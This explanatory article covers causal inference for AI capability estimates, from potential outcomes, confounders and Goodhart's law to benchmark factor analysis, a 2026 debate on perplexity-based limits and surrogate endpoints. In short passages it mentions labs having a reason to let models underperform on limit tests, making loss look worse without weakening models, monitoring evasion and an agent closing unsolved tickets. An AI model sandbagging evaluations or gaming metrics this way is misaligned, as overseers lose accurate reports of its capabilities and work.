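# Causal inference for AI capability estimates: benchmark correlations, experiments, instrumental variables and natural experiments

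## What makes a capability estimate causal?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. In τ-bench Retail, for instance, a language model acts as a customer-support agent that looks up accounts and manages orders for simulated shoppers, and the rule marks each task as a success or a failure. A benchmark score is a system's measured performance on the tasks, usually a percentage. Most people want the score because they care about a real-world outcome, such as completed work, a correct diagnosis or a successful attack. A capability estimate connects the score to such outcomes. It is a claim, with its uncertainty, about what an AI system can do or enable under stated conditions.

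One widely quoted capability estimate is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford conference in April 2026 where the researcher David Rein put the time horizon of frontier models at about a day.

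Getting from a score to such a claim takes an inference. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, start from classical test theory, which treats a score as true ability plus random error. They argue that AI systems break this model, because their performance shifts systematically with things that have little to do with ability. They write the score on item i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

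where θᵢ is the ability of interest, s the shift due to the item's phrasing, r the shift due to settings such as sampling temperature, g the shift due to context such as the system prompt, and εᵢ the noise. If an evaluator adds more questions, the noise averages out. The shifts r and g stay, since every question shares the same settings and context.

A capability estimate is causal when it describes what would change if somebody acted. An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing, made so that its consequences can be measured. Control is the ability to change an outcome by acting, as opposed to only predicting it.

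### One score, four questions

People use the same score to answer four different questions. A buyer may want to know how a new model will do on tasks outside the benchmark. This is prediction, because nobody intervenes on anything, and a stable correlation across past models may be enough. Some of these correlations are very strong. Benjamin Recht pointed out at the Stanford conference that models' accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, is linearly related to their accuracy on a second version of the test. Recht's explanation is that both tests measure one underlying ability, with items of different difficulty.

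A developer who asks how adding more computer code to the training data would change a model's capabilities is asking a causal question. Past models trained on more code also differed in size, age and developer, so the correlation between code and capability reflects those differences too. A hospital considering giving its doctors a model is also asking a causal question, but the treatment is access to the model. The hospital needs to compare how the same doctors perform with and without the model, and a score earned by the model alone measures neither.

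Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold can be a causal or a descriptive question, depending on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains both kinds. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This threshold is causal because it concerns the effect of giving people the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added another causal threshold in March 2025, for capabilities that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity is descriptive, since it involves no comparison between people with and without the model. One way for a model to meet it is to find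 and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human intervention. Evaluators can look for that directly, although a failure to see it may only mean poor elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out a model's best performance).

OpenAI's model Astra went through this assessment in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had convinced the company that the model met the threshold. Acting on the first, weaker finding was reasonable. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) stresses that decision is a separate task from both prediction and causal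 inference, and that even a well-calibrated probability does not determine what to do until someone specifies how bad it would be to be wrong.

Medicine has long known that a good predictor of an outcome may be useless for changing it. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. Prior hospitalisation may be a useful predictor, but nobody would try to save lives by keeping patients out of hospital. They make an exception for systems with known rules, such as the game of Go, where a program can simulate what follows any move. A model in a test environment comes fairly close to that, because an evaluator can rerun it with one setting changed, but a hospital where doctors use the model does not.

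### Potential outcomes

The standard notation for causal questions starts with a treatment that has two levels, such as access to a coding agent (1) or no access (0). Each developer i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), the work they would complete with access, and Yᵢ(0), the work they would complete over the same weeks without it. The effect on that developer is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because the developer either has access during those weeks or doesn't. Comparing a developer's work without the agent in May to their work with it in June doesn't solve the problem. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats one person at two times as two separate units, each with one outcome missing.

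Researchers therefore usually try to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average. This average can be positive even when most individuals lose, if a minority gains a lot.

An estimate can depend heavily on how units come to receive the treatment, as the textbook shows with a simulation of 500 patients. The treatment harms them on average, changing their outcome by about −0.5. When a doctor with perfect foresight treats exactly the patients it will not harm, the treated do better than the untreated by 2.17. When a doctor assigns treatment by coin toss, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. The foresighted doctor's comparison is also skewed because the patients who would do well anyway gain most from treatment. In a very large group, that doctor's gap would be 2.29, of which 1.65 is the difference the two groups would have shown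 without treatment and 0.64 is the average benefit to the treated. Neither part is the effect of treating everyone. A firm has the same problem if it gives its coding agent to the developers most likely to benefit and then compares them with the rest.

The notation also assumes that one developer's outcome doesn't depend on whether another has access. This fails if developers with the agent produce code that developers without it have to review. A second assumption is that "access" means the same thing for every developer. If some get an old model with a tight usage limit and others get the newest model without limits, Yᵢ(1) has no single value.

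A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and small changes in wording produce different estimands. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies when a reviewer should step in while an AI agent works. Suppose the agent in τ-bench Retail proposes a call that would cancel an order. The paper distinguishes the effect of reviewing this call while later calls are still reviewed at random, the effect of reviewing this call and no later ones, and the effect of a policy of reviewing every cancellation compared with never reviewing anything. The effects of single reviews do not generally add up to the effect of the policy, because each review can change what the agent does next and how many later calls there are to review. Records of ordinary benchmark runs may suggest promising moments for review, but cannot by themselves identify any of these effects.

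### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-notation expresses the same contrast in probabilities. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among units that happen to have X = x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y if somebody sets X to x. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that in a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, the do-operation removes the arrows that point to X and leaves everything else unchanged. For a treatment that someone can assign, such as a drug or a software licence, P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the distribution of Y(1). According to *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023), the two approaches generally give different answers for attributes that nobody can assign, such as race.

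An invented example shows how much an observed difference can differ from the effect of an intervention. Half of all software teams are experienced. Experienced teams deliver on time in 80% of cases and inexperienced teams in 40%, and a coding agent doesn't change either rate. But 90% of experienced teams adopt the agent, compared with 10% of inexperienced teams. Because the two groups are the same size, 90% of adopters are experienced, and the on-time rate among adopters is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The rate among the other teams is 44%, so the observed gap is 32 percentage points. Yet the overall rate would be 60% whether a manager gave the agent to every team or took it away from every team.

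Experience is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either causing the other. To adjust for it, take the difference within each level of experience, then average these differences, weighting each by that group's share of all teams. Such an adjustment can reverse a conclusion. In a well-known dataset on a job training programme, which Ding's textbook reanalyses, trainees earned about $8,500 less than non-trainees. After adjustment for background characteristics, they earned about $1,070 more, with a standard error of $554. Among AI models, size is an obvious candidate for a confounder. Larger models tend to score higher on both mathematics and coding, so the two scores would correlate even if skill at one contributed nothing to the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that some of the "capabilities"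 that statisticians extract from tables of scores may be proxies for model size.

A mediator lies on the path from treatment to outcome. If a coding agent helps teams deliver on time by shortening the search for bugs, then debugging time is a mediator. Comparing only teams with equal debugging times removes this benefit from the estimate. Adjusting for a mediator can even make a harmful exposure look protective. Hernán and colleagues note that among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked in pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. Because smoking lowers birthweight, an algorithm that adjusts for birthweight may make smoking appear to protect these babies.

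A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it creates a correlation between them even if they are independent. Suppose half the models a company trains are strong, and half of both the strong and the weak ones are cheap to run. The company releases every model that is strong, cheap or both. All the expensive models on the market are then strong, but only half of the cheap ones are. A customer who sees only released models may wrongly conclude that cutting costs makes models weaker.

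To estimate a total effect, an analyst should adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. A confounder and a mediator can produce exactly the same correlations, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how the system works.

### Why a score makes a poor treatment

The question of how ten more benchmark points would affect the work that gets done usually has no definite answer, because a developer can raise the score in ways that have different consequences for work. The developer can train on more data, let the model reason for longer, reword the prompt, or let the test questions leak into the training data. The score only measures capability, so none of these acts affects work through the score. In Jo and Wilson's equation, some of them change θ, while others change only the shifts around it.

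Epidemiologists have argued over the same point for years, using body mass index as the example. Diet, exercise and surgery all lower it but affect health differently, so Ding's textbook treats an intervention on body mass index as ill-defined until someone specifies the method. This position is associated with a maxim from the 1980s, "no causation without manipulation". *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop researchers from counting obesity or high blood pressure as causes, even though much successful research does so. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) contrasts it with a broader school, including Pearl, that allows purely theoretical interventions. The dispute matters less for capability estimates than it might seem, because even someone who accepts that a model's capability causes outcomes may need to know how it would be changed before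 estimating the size of the effect.

*Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) offers a way to interpret an observed relation between a constructed measure and an outcome. It treats each value of the measure as a label that covers several "versions of treatment". If nothing confounds the versions with the outcome after adjustment, and the label carries no further information about the outcome once the version is known, the relation equals the result of a hypothetical trial. In that trial, one group receives versions drawn at random from those with the higher value, and the other receives versions drawn at random from those with the lower value. For benchmarks, this would mean replacing a random model that scores 60 with a random model that scores 70, which is close to what a buyer does. The relation gives little guidance to a developer who raises one model's score from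 60 to 70 by a particular method, because that is a different intervention.

A composite measure can obscure which of its components matter, as VanderWeele's own example shows. In a study of 76,362 nurses, those with the highest scores on a social-integration index had a 21% lower rate of new heart disease than those with the lowest. The index added together scores for religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marriage. Only frequent religious attendance showed a clear association of its own, so joining a club would raise the index with no evident benefit to the heart. A benchmark average over many kinds of task can likewise lead readers to assume that improvement on any of them would have the effect associated with the average.

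There is one case where a score really does act as a cause, when people respond to the published number, for instance by buying the model at the top of a ranking. The treatment there is publication, and a researcher could randomise it. Otherwise the well-defined treatments are things that somebody can set directly:

| Treatment | A contrast that defines it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same training recipe with and without a given set of documents | Training run |
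| Compute | The same recipe with more or less training compute, or the same model with a longer or shorter limit on reasoning | Training run or task attempt |
| Model version | A new model against its predecessor on the same work | Task or user |
| Access | People with the model against people with their usual tools | Person, team or firm |
| Test wording | The same question in two phrasings | Test item |

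Causal estimates differ in how much they explain. A new model version usually combines new data, more compute and different tuning. Its effect on users is well-defined, but knowing that effect doesn't help someone decide which of the three to invest more in.

### Identification and estimation

After naming the treatment and the estimand, a researcher still has to do identification and estimation. Identification means showing that the data and stated assumptions together determine the estimand. Estimation means approximating its value from a finite sample, with a margin of error. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests AI systems on 174 causal questions drawn from published research and textbooks. It scores identification and estimation separately because a system can choose a bad design and still do the calculations correctly.

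The software teams example shows why the order matters. Suppose nobody recorded the teams' experience. An analyst sees that half of the teams use the agent, and that 76% of those teams deliver on time, compared with 44% of the others. These figures would arise in the world described above, where the agent has no effect. They would also arise if teams adopted the agent at random and it raised the on-time rate by 32 percentage points. Data on a million more teams would make the percentages more precise but would not help the analyst tell which explanation is correct.

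Sosa and Betancourt define an estimand as identified if any two possible states of the world that would generate the same distribution of data also agree on the estimand. They prove that if two worlds generate the same distribution but disagree on the estimand, no method can converge on the right answer in both, whatever the sample size or computing power. To see why, suppose we draw an interval around each of the two true answers, small enough that the intervals do not overlap. With enough data, a method that works in both worlds would almost always give an estimate inside the interval for whichever world is real. But the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimates do too, and they cannot almost always fall in two separate intervals.

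Whether data identify an average effect therefore depends on how they were produced. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, lists the usual conditions: the treatment must be the same for everyone who receives it, every kind of unit must have some chance of each treatment level, and the treated and untreated groups must be comparable, at least after adjustment for what the researchers measured. Random assignment makes the groups comparable by design, but strictly it identifies the effect of being assigned the treatment, since a developer may receive a licence for a coding agent and never open it. Without randomisation, researchers have to assume comparability, and the data cannot confirm it. They can then look for an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment and is otherwise unconnected with the outcome, or report the whole range of effects that the data allow. For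 the software teams, without any assumption about the unobserved outcomes, that range runs from −34 to +66 percentage points.

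## Why can a benchmark predict outcomes and still mislead about what to change?

Suppose AI models differ in capability, C, and test preparation, T, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Test preparation here means work that raises the score and does nothing else, such as drilling a model in the benchmark's answer format. The benchmark score is S = C + T, and the outcome buyers care about is Y = C. The score has variance 10, and its covariance with the outcome is 9. Their correlation is therefore 9/√(10 × 9), or about 0.95, and a regression of Y on S has a slope of 9/10 = 0.9.

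Few real benchmarks predict an outcome that well. A buyer choosing between two existing models whose scores differ by 5 can expect the outcomes to differ by 4.5, and on average will be right. But if a developer raises one model's T by 5, its score rises by 5 and the regression predicts a gain of 4.5 in the outcome, while the true gain is zero. If the developer had raised C by 5 instead, the regression would have predicted the same 4.5, and the true gain would have been 5. The slope is 0.9 because 90% of the variance in existing models' scores comes from capability, which counts fully towards the outcome, and 10% from preparation, which doesn't count at all. If developers compete on preparation until T varies as much as C, the slope falls to 0.5 and the correlation to about 0.71.

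The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern is liable to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Manheim and Garrabrant later divided Goodhart's law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional form, the metric is an imperfect measure of the goal, so the top scorer tends to be worse than its score suggests. For example, if models that score 10 points above average are on average only 9 points above average in capability, a buyer can discount the score. In the extremal form, selecting for high scores leads into a range where the old relation no longer holds. In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the metric.

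The causal form applies when the metric and the goal are correlated but changing the metric need not change the goal. For example, raising T raises the score without changing the goal. No single discount can correct for this, because a gain in T should be discounted by 100% and a gain in C not at all, and you can't tell from the score which one rose.

A benchmark can mislead about what to change even when nobody prepares for the test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a reward model, a program that grades another model's answers in place of human judges. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so that length predicts quality. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and anyone who selects the answers it grades highest will get longer answers that are no better.

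### Why scores correlate across models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, with every pair positively correlated. These correlations don't show that training a model in one skill would improve the rest, because there are several other reasons why the scores would be correlated.

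Model size is one likely confounder. Zhu describes a 2026 study by Kearns of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Kearns used a fitted scaling law to predict each score from the model's size, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. This lowered the average correlation between scores from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the correlation, but much of it remained.

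Developers of frontier models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores (R² = 0.505). Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 59.6%. Zhu doesn't treat the date trend as noise, because later models come with newer data, better algorithms and more post-training. But release date stands for all these improvements together and can't be adopted on its own, so it doesn't help someone decide what to change.

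A shared base model also creates correlation. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. If a hundred people fine-tune the same base model, the leaderboard gains a hundred rows from one pretraining run, and an analysis that treats those rows as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

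Training data can work in either direction. If a developer adds a large collection of exam questions, scores rise together on every test that resembles an exam. Uneven preparation can also make benchmarks disagree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave models the same training for a benchmark before testing them on it. The rankings from different benchmarks then largely agreed, and a single dimension was enough to describe almost the whole table of scores. Some of what looks like specialised talent on a leaderboard may therefore be specialised practice. (How much leaked test questions add to a score is something that experiments on training can measure.)

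Finally, developers choose which models to publish, and publication can act as a collider, as in the earlier example of strong and cheap models. Suppose C and T in the opening example follow normal distributions, and developers publish only models with above-average scores. Among published models, the slope of outcome on score is still 0.9, but the correlation drops to about 0.88. C and T, which were unrelated before this selection, now correlate at about −0.30.

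Evaluators also introduce selection when they choose which models to run on which tests. Zhu's snapshot contained 548 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting), but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu limits the conclusions to those 96.

### Forecasting from other people's models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used these correlations to fit scaling laws to models that other people had already trained. The conventional method is to train models of several sizes by one recipe and fit a curve, which few academics can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families, such as Llama-2 in its three sizes, on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

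They first applied principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted averages that capture most of the variation in a table. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. Ruan and colleagues treated these components as a short list of capabilities, S, and linked them to compute and to harder tasks with two equations:

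S ≈ θ_f log(compute) + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α

The first equation describes how efficiently a family f turns compute into capabilities. Within each family, the fit for the main component was close, with R² above 0.9. The second equation predicts the error rate E on a harder task, and σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. Its coefficients are the same for every family, so models from all families can help estimate them.

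Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps. They could also predict the gains larger models would get from prompting methods such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning.

Models in one family share a recipe and differ mainly in size and amount of data, so θ_f is fairly close to the effect of giving that recipe more compute. No comparable argument supports reading β as the effect of an intervention. Ruan and colleagues write that their law identifies programming capabilities as "driving" agent performance, but they observed only that programming scores carry a large weight in the prediction. The weight is a reason to run an experiment with more code in the training data, but a developer can't use it to predict the result, because models trained on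 more code also differ in other ways.

### One common cause or many direct links?

Researchers use factor analysis to try to explain the correlations between scores, which goes further than prediction. It attributes these correlations to a few unobserved variables, called factors, that each influence several scores. How many factors researchers find depends partly on the rule they use for counting them. According to Zhu's survey of earlier work, one group found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and another found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

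Zhu chose a rule for counting factors before the analysis, and it gave one. Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional work or tasks done by agents, but they did not form a separate factor. Yet when Zhu hid each of these benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors predicted better than one. Mean squared error improved by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has variance 1. This advantage is small, and it reversed when Zhu replaced linear models with decision trees. So it is still unclear how many capabilities underlie the scores, let alone how they affect each other.

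Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In a hierarchical structure, a general factor influences a separate ability for each benchmark, and these abilities influence the answers. In a bifactor structure, the general factor influences the answers directly, alongside benchmark-specific abilities that are unrelated to it. Both structures scored 0.05 on a standard index of misfit, where lower is better. They also predicted held-out answers about equally well, and would rank a right answer above a wrong one 94% and 95% of the time. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure for further work. The choice may be harmless when describing scores, but it matters more to a developer, because raising the general factor also raises the specific abilities only in the hierarchical structure.

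The problem goes deeper, because correlations may not even show that a general factor exists. Take three skills, A, B and D, each with variance 1, where every pair correlates at 0.64. Here are two explanations:

- **Common cause.** A general factor g, also with variance 1, influences all three. Each skill equals 0.8g plus its own independent noise, so each pair correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- **Direct links.** There is no general factor. B equals 0.64A plus noise, and D equals 0.39A + 0.39B plus noise. A and B then correlate at 0.64, and so do A and D, since 0.39 + 0.39 × 0.64 ≈ 0.64. The correlation between B and D comes out the same.

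If everything follows a normal distribution, the two explanations imply exactly the same data, so testing more models cannot tell them apart. But they predict different effects of training. If a developer raises A by one unit without directly changing anything else, B and D stay where they are under the common cause, but each rises by 0.64 under the direct links. The data also don't show which way the links run. Because the three correlations are equal, the skills can swap places, and a network in which D influences A fits just as well.

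With more than three skills, a single common cause restricts the pattern of correlations, so data can count against it. But an analyst can usually make the model fit by adding another factor or a few correlated errors, and a network with enough links between skills can match any set of correlations. To choose between the common-cause and network explanations, the analyst has to intervene on a skill or bring in an assumption from outside the data.

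### Drawing arrows between capabilities

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to get past this obstacle without experiments. They used the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They treated the base model as the confounder, since a strong base can raise every score of the models built on it, and so compared fine-tuned models only with others made from the same base.

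Jin and colleagues assumed that, within each group, a few hidden capabilities form a chain of causes. Each capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities before it plus its own source of variation, and these sources are independent of each other. They also assumed that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of capabilities, with the same weights in every group. They then applied independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to each group. The method works only if the sources do not follow normal distributions. Other distributions carry information that correlations leave out, and the study uses it to break the tie in the example above. Finally, they searched for one set of benchmark weights that fitted all the groups.

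They recovered three capabilities. The first tracked BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, and they interpreted it as general ability. It influenced the second, which tracked IFEval, a test of following instructions. The second influenced the third, which was almost identical to the score on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. If this is right, teaching a model to follow instructions should make it better at mathematics.

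The arrows depend heavily on the assumption that each source acts directly on only one capability. Suppose many people fine-tune with a popular dataset that contains both instructions and worked mathematics problems. Models trained on more of it will improve at both following instructions and mathematics, even if the first skill does nothing for the second. The scores would look the same if the dataset taught only instruction following and that skill then improved mathematics. Holding the base model fixed doesn't remove this confounder, because it lies in the fine-tuning.

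The results also depend on the choice of base models. Among the eight most common ones, only five produced similar patterns of scores, and Jin and colleagues dropped one of the five because the remaining four fitted the causal model best. They state that their causal conclusions apply only to those four: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In a 2025 blog post on the study, they report that when they added two smaller models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and following instructions. This makes its causal link to the second capability doubtful, though the link from following instructions to mathematics held up better. They also raise the problem of selection, since people fine-tune Qwen models especially often, probably because the gains are large and easy to see.

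Even when all the assumptions hold, the data don't determine the capabilities completely. They would fit equally well if the second capability were replaced by a mixture of itself and the first, or the third by a mixture of all three. Jin and colleagues chose the versions that best matched individual benchmarks. This is a sensible convention, but it means that the label "instruction following" partly reflects their decision to pick a version that resembled IFEval.

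They did test the second arrow with an intervention, by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval's instructions:

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH Level 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Jin and colleagues take these results, and the higher mathematics scores of published instruction-tuned models, as support for the arrow, but the support is weak. Mathematics scores rose by 5 and 3 points in the two Qwen models, but not in the two models whose IFEval scores rose most. This pattern doesn't refute the arrow either, because the causal model doesn't cover Gemma and predicts a larger effect for Qwen than for Llama. The published instruction-tuned models provide little evidence because their developers changed many things at once.

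Training on IFEval's own instructions may also raise the IFEval score partly by preparing the model for the test. If so, its ability to follow instructions improved less than the table suggests. Where mathematics did improve, Jin and colleagues warn that part of such a gain may come from better instruction-following rather than better mathematical reasoning. A developer could reasonably use their diagram to decide which experiment to run first, but it would be a mistake to plan a training budget around it.

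### When correlation is enough

A forecaster can ignore most of these problems as long as developers keep making models the same way. In the opening example, the regression works on next year's models if their scores come from the same mixture of capability and preparation, even if the forecaster doesn't know what that mixture is. Observation also takes little compute. Ruan and colleagues found that other researchers could make similar forecasts by evaluating only 10 to 20 well-chosen models, whereas an experiment on pretraining may require training several large models from scratch.

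The research group Epoch AI bases its forecasts on observation. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extends the trend of the best models to get what it calls a "naive forecast". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with the break in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anyone who had extended the old trend at the start of 2024 would have forecast too little progress. The old data were sound, but developers changed how they made models.

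### Perplexity as a speed limit

Sometimes the forecast itself gives people a reason to change how they make models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether to use a very successful predictor of capability to limit AI development.

The predictor is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word or piece of a word, an evaluator takes the probability that the model gave it based on the preceding text. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. Labs measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large amount of text.

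In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that labs would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's published figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the proposal and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026),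 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

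Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relates Kaplan's evidence, which includes OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. These models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect exactly, but it does show that capability can rise a lot while loss barely changes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little although they are almost three years apart.

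The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could, with almost no effort, make their loss look worse without weakening the model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Test preparation does the opposite, making a score look better without improving the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

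The third drawback is that a rule limiting only pretraining will lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. This shift would change the relation between loss and capability that had made the limit look like a good idea.

Kaplan would add other measures to loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first captures gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but it relies on test scores, and a lab that wants to stay below a limit has a reason to let its model do badly on the test. Kaplan also suggests placing outside auditors in the labs to check the measurements, which would help with this problem whichever measure the labs choose.

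Perplexity still differs from test preparation because better pretraining makes models more capable, so a genuine limit on it would close off one source of progress. To estimate how much progress would remain, Ivanov predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from base-model perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov argues that if this result carried over to the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

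But that figure comes from nineteen models made by labs that were free to improve their pretraining, so we can't use it to infer what labs would achieve under a limit. They would move people and computing power to reinforcement learning, which might speed up progress at fixed perplexity. Progress might also slow down if reinforcement learning has diminishing returns on a base model that no longer improves. Ivanov says that the trend may not hold under a limit.

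## When can a benchmark stand in for a real-world outcome?

Medical researchers have studied for decades when a good predictor can serve as a surrogate, an easily measured quantity that they use in place of the outcome of interest. A surrogate can shorten trials. In trials of post-surgery treatment for one type of early breast cancer, it took about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about 6 years for 20% to relapse or die. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) points out that using time to relapse or death as a surrogate for survival might therefore halve the time to a result. A benchmark is also a surrogate if a company uses it to decide whether a new model will help its customers.

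The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989): a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture the whole relation between treatment and outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the central requirement is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

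Prentice's criterion requires that, once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose a firm uses the share of automated tests that its code passes as a surrogate for delivering on time. Among teams whose code passes the same share of tests, those with a coding agent must then deliver on time as often as those without one. The criterion fails if the agent also writes code that takes longer to review. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the criterion as a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

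A surrogate can also improve while the outcome it stands in for gets worse. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with cardiac death, so doctors had reason to hope that drugs which suppress them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this, randomising only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so the surrogate had improved in all of them. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia caused two-thirds of the deaths.

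*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the CAST drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The same could happen to a company that judges its support agent by how many tickets the agent closes on the first reply. Customers whose tickets close quickly may well be happier on average, but if the company trains the agent to close more tickets, the agent may start closing tickets it hasn't solved.

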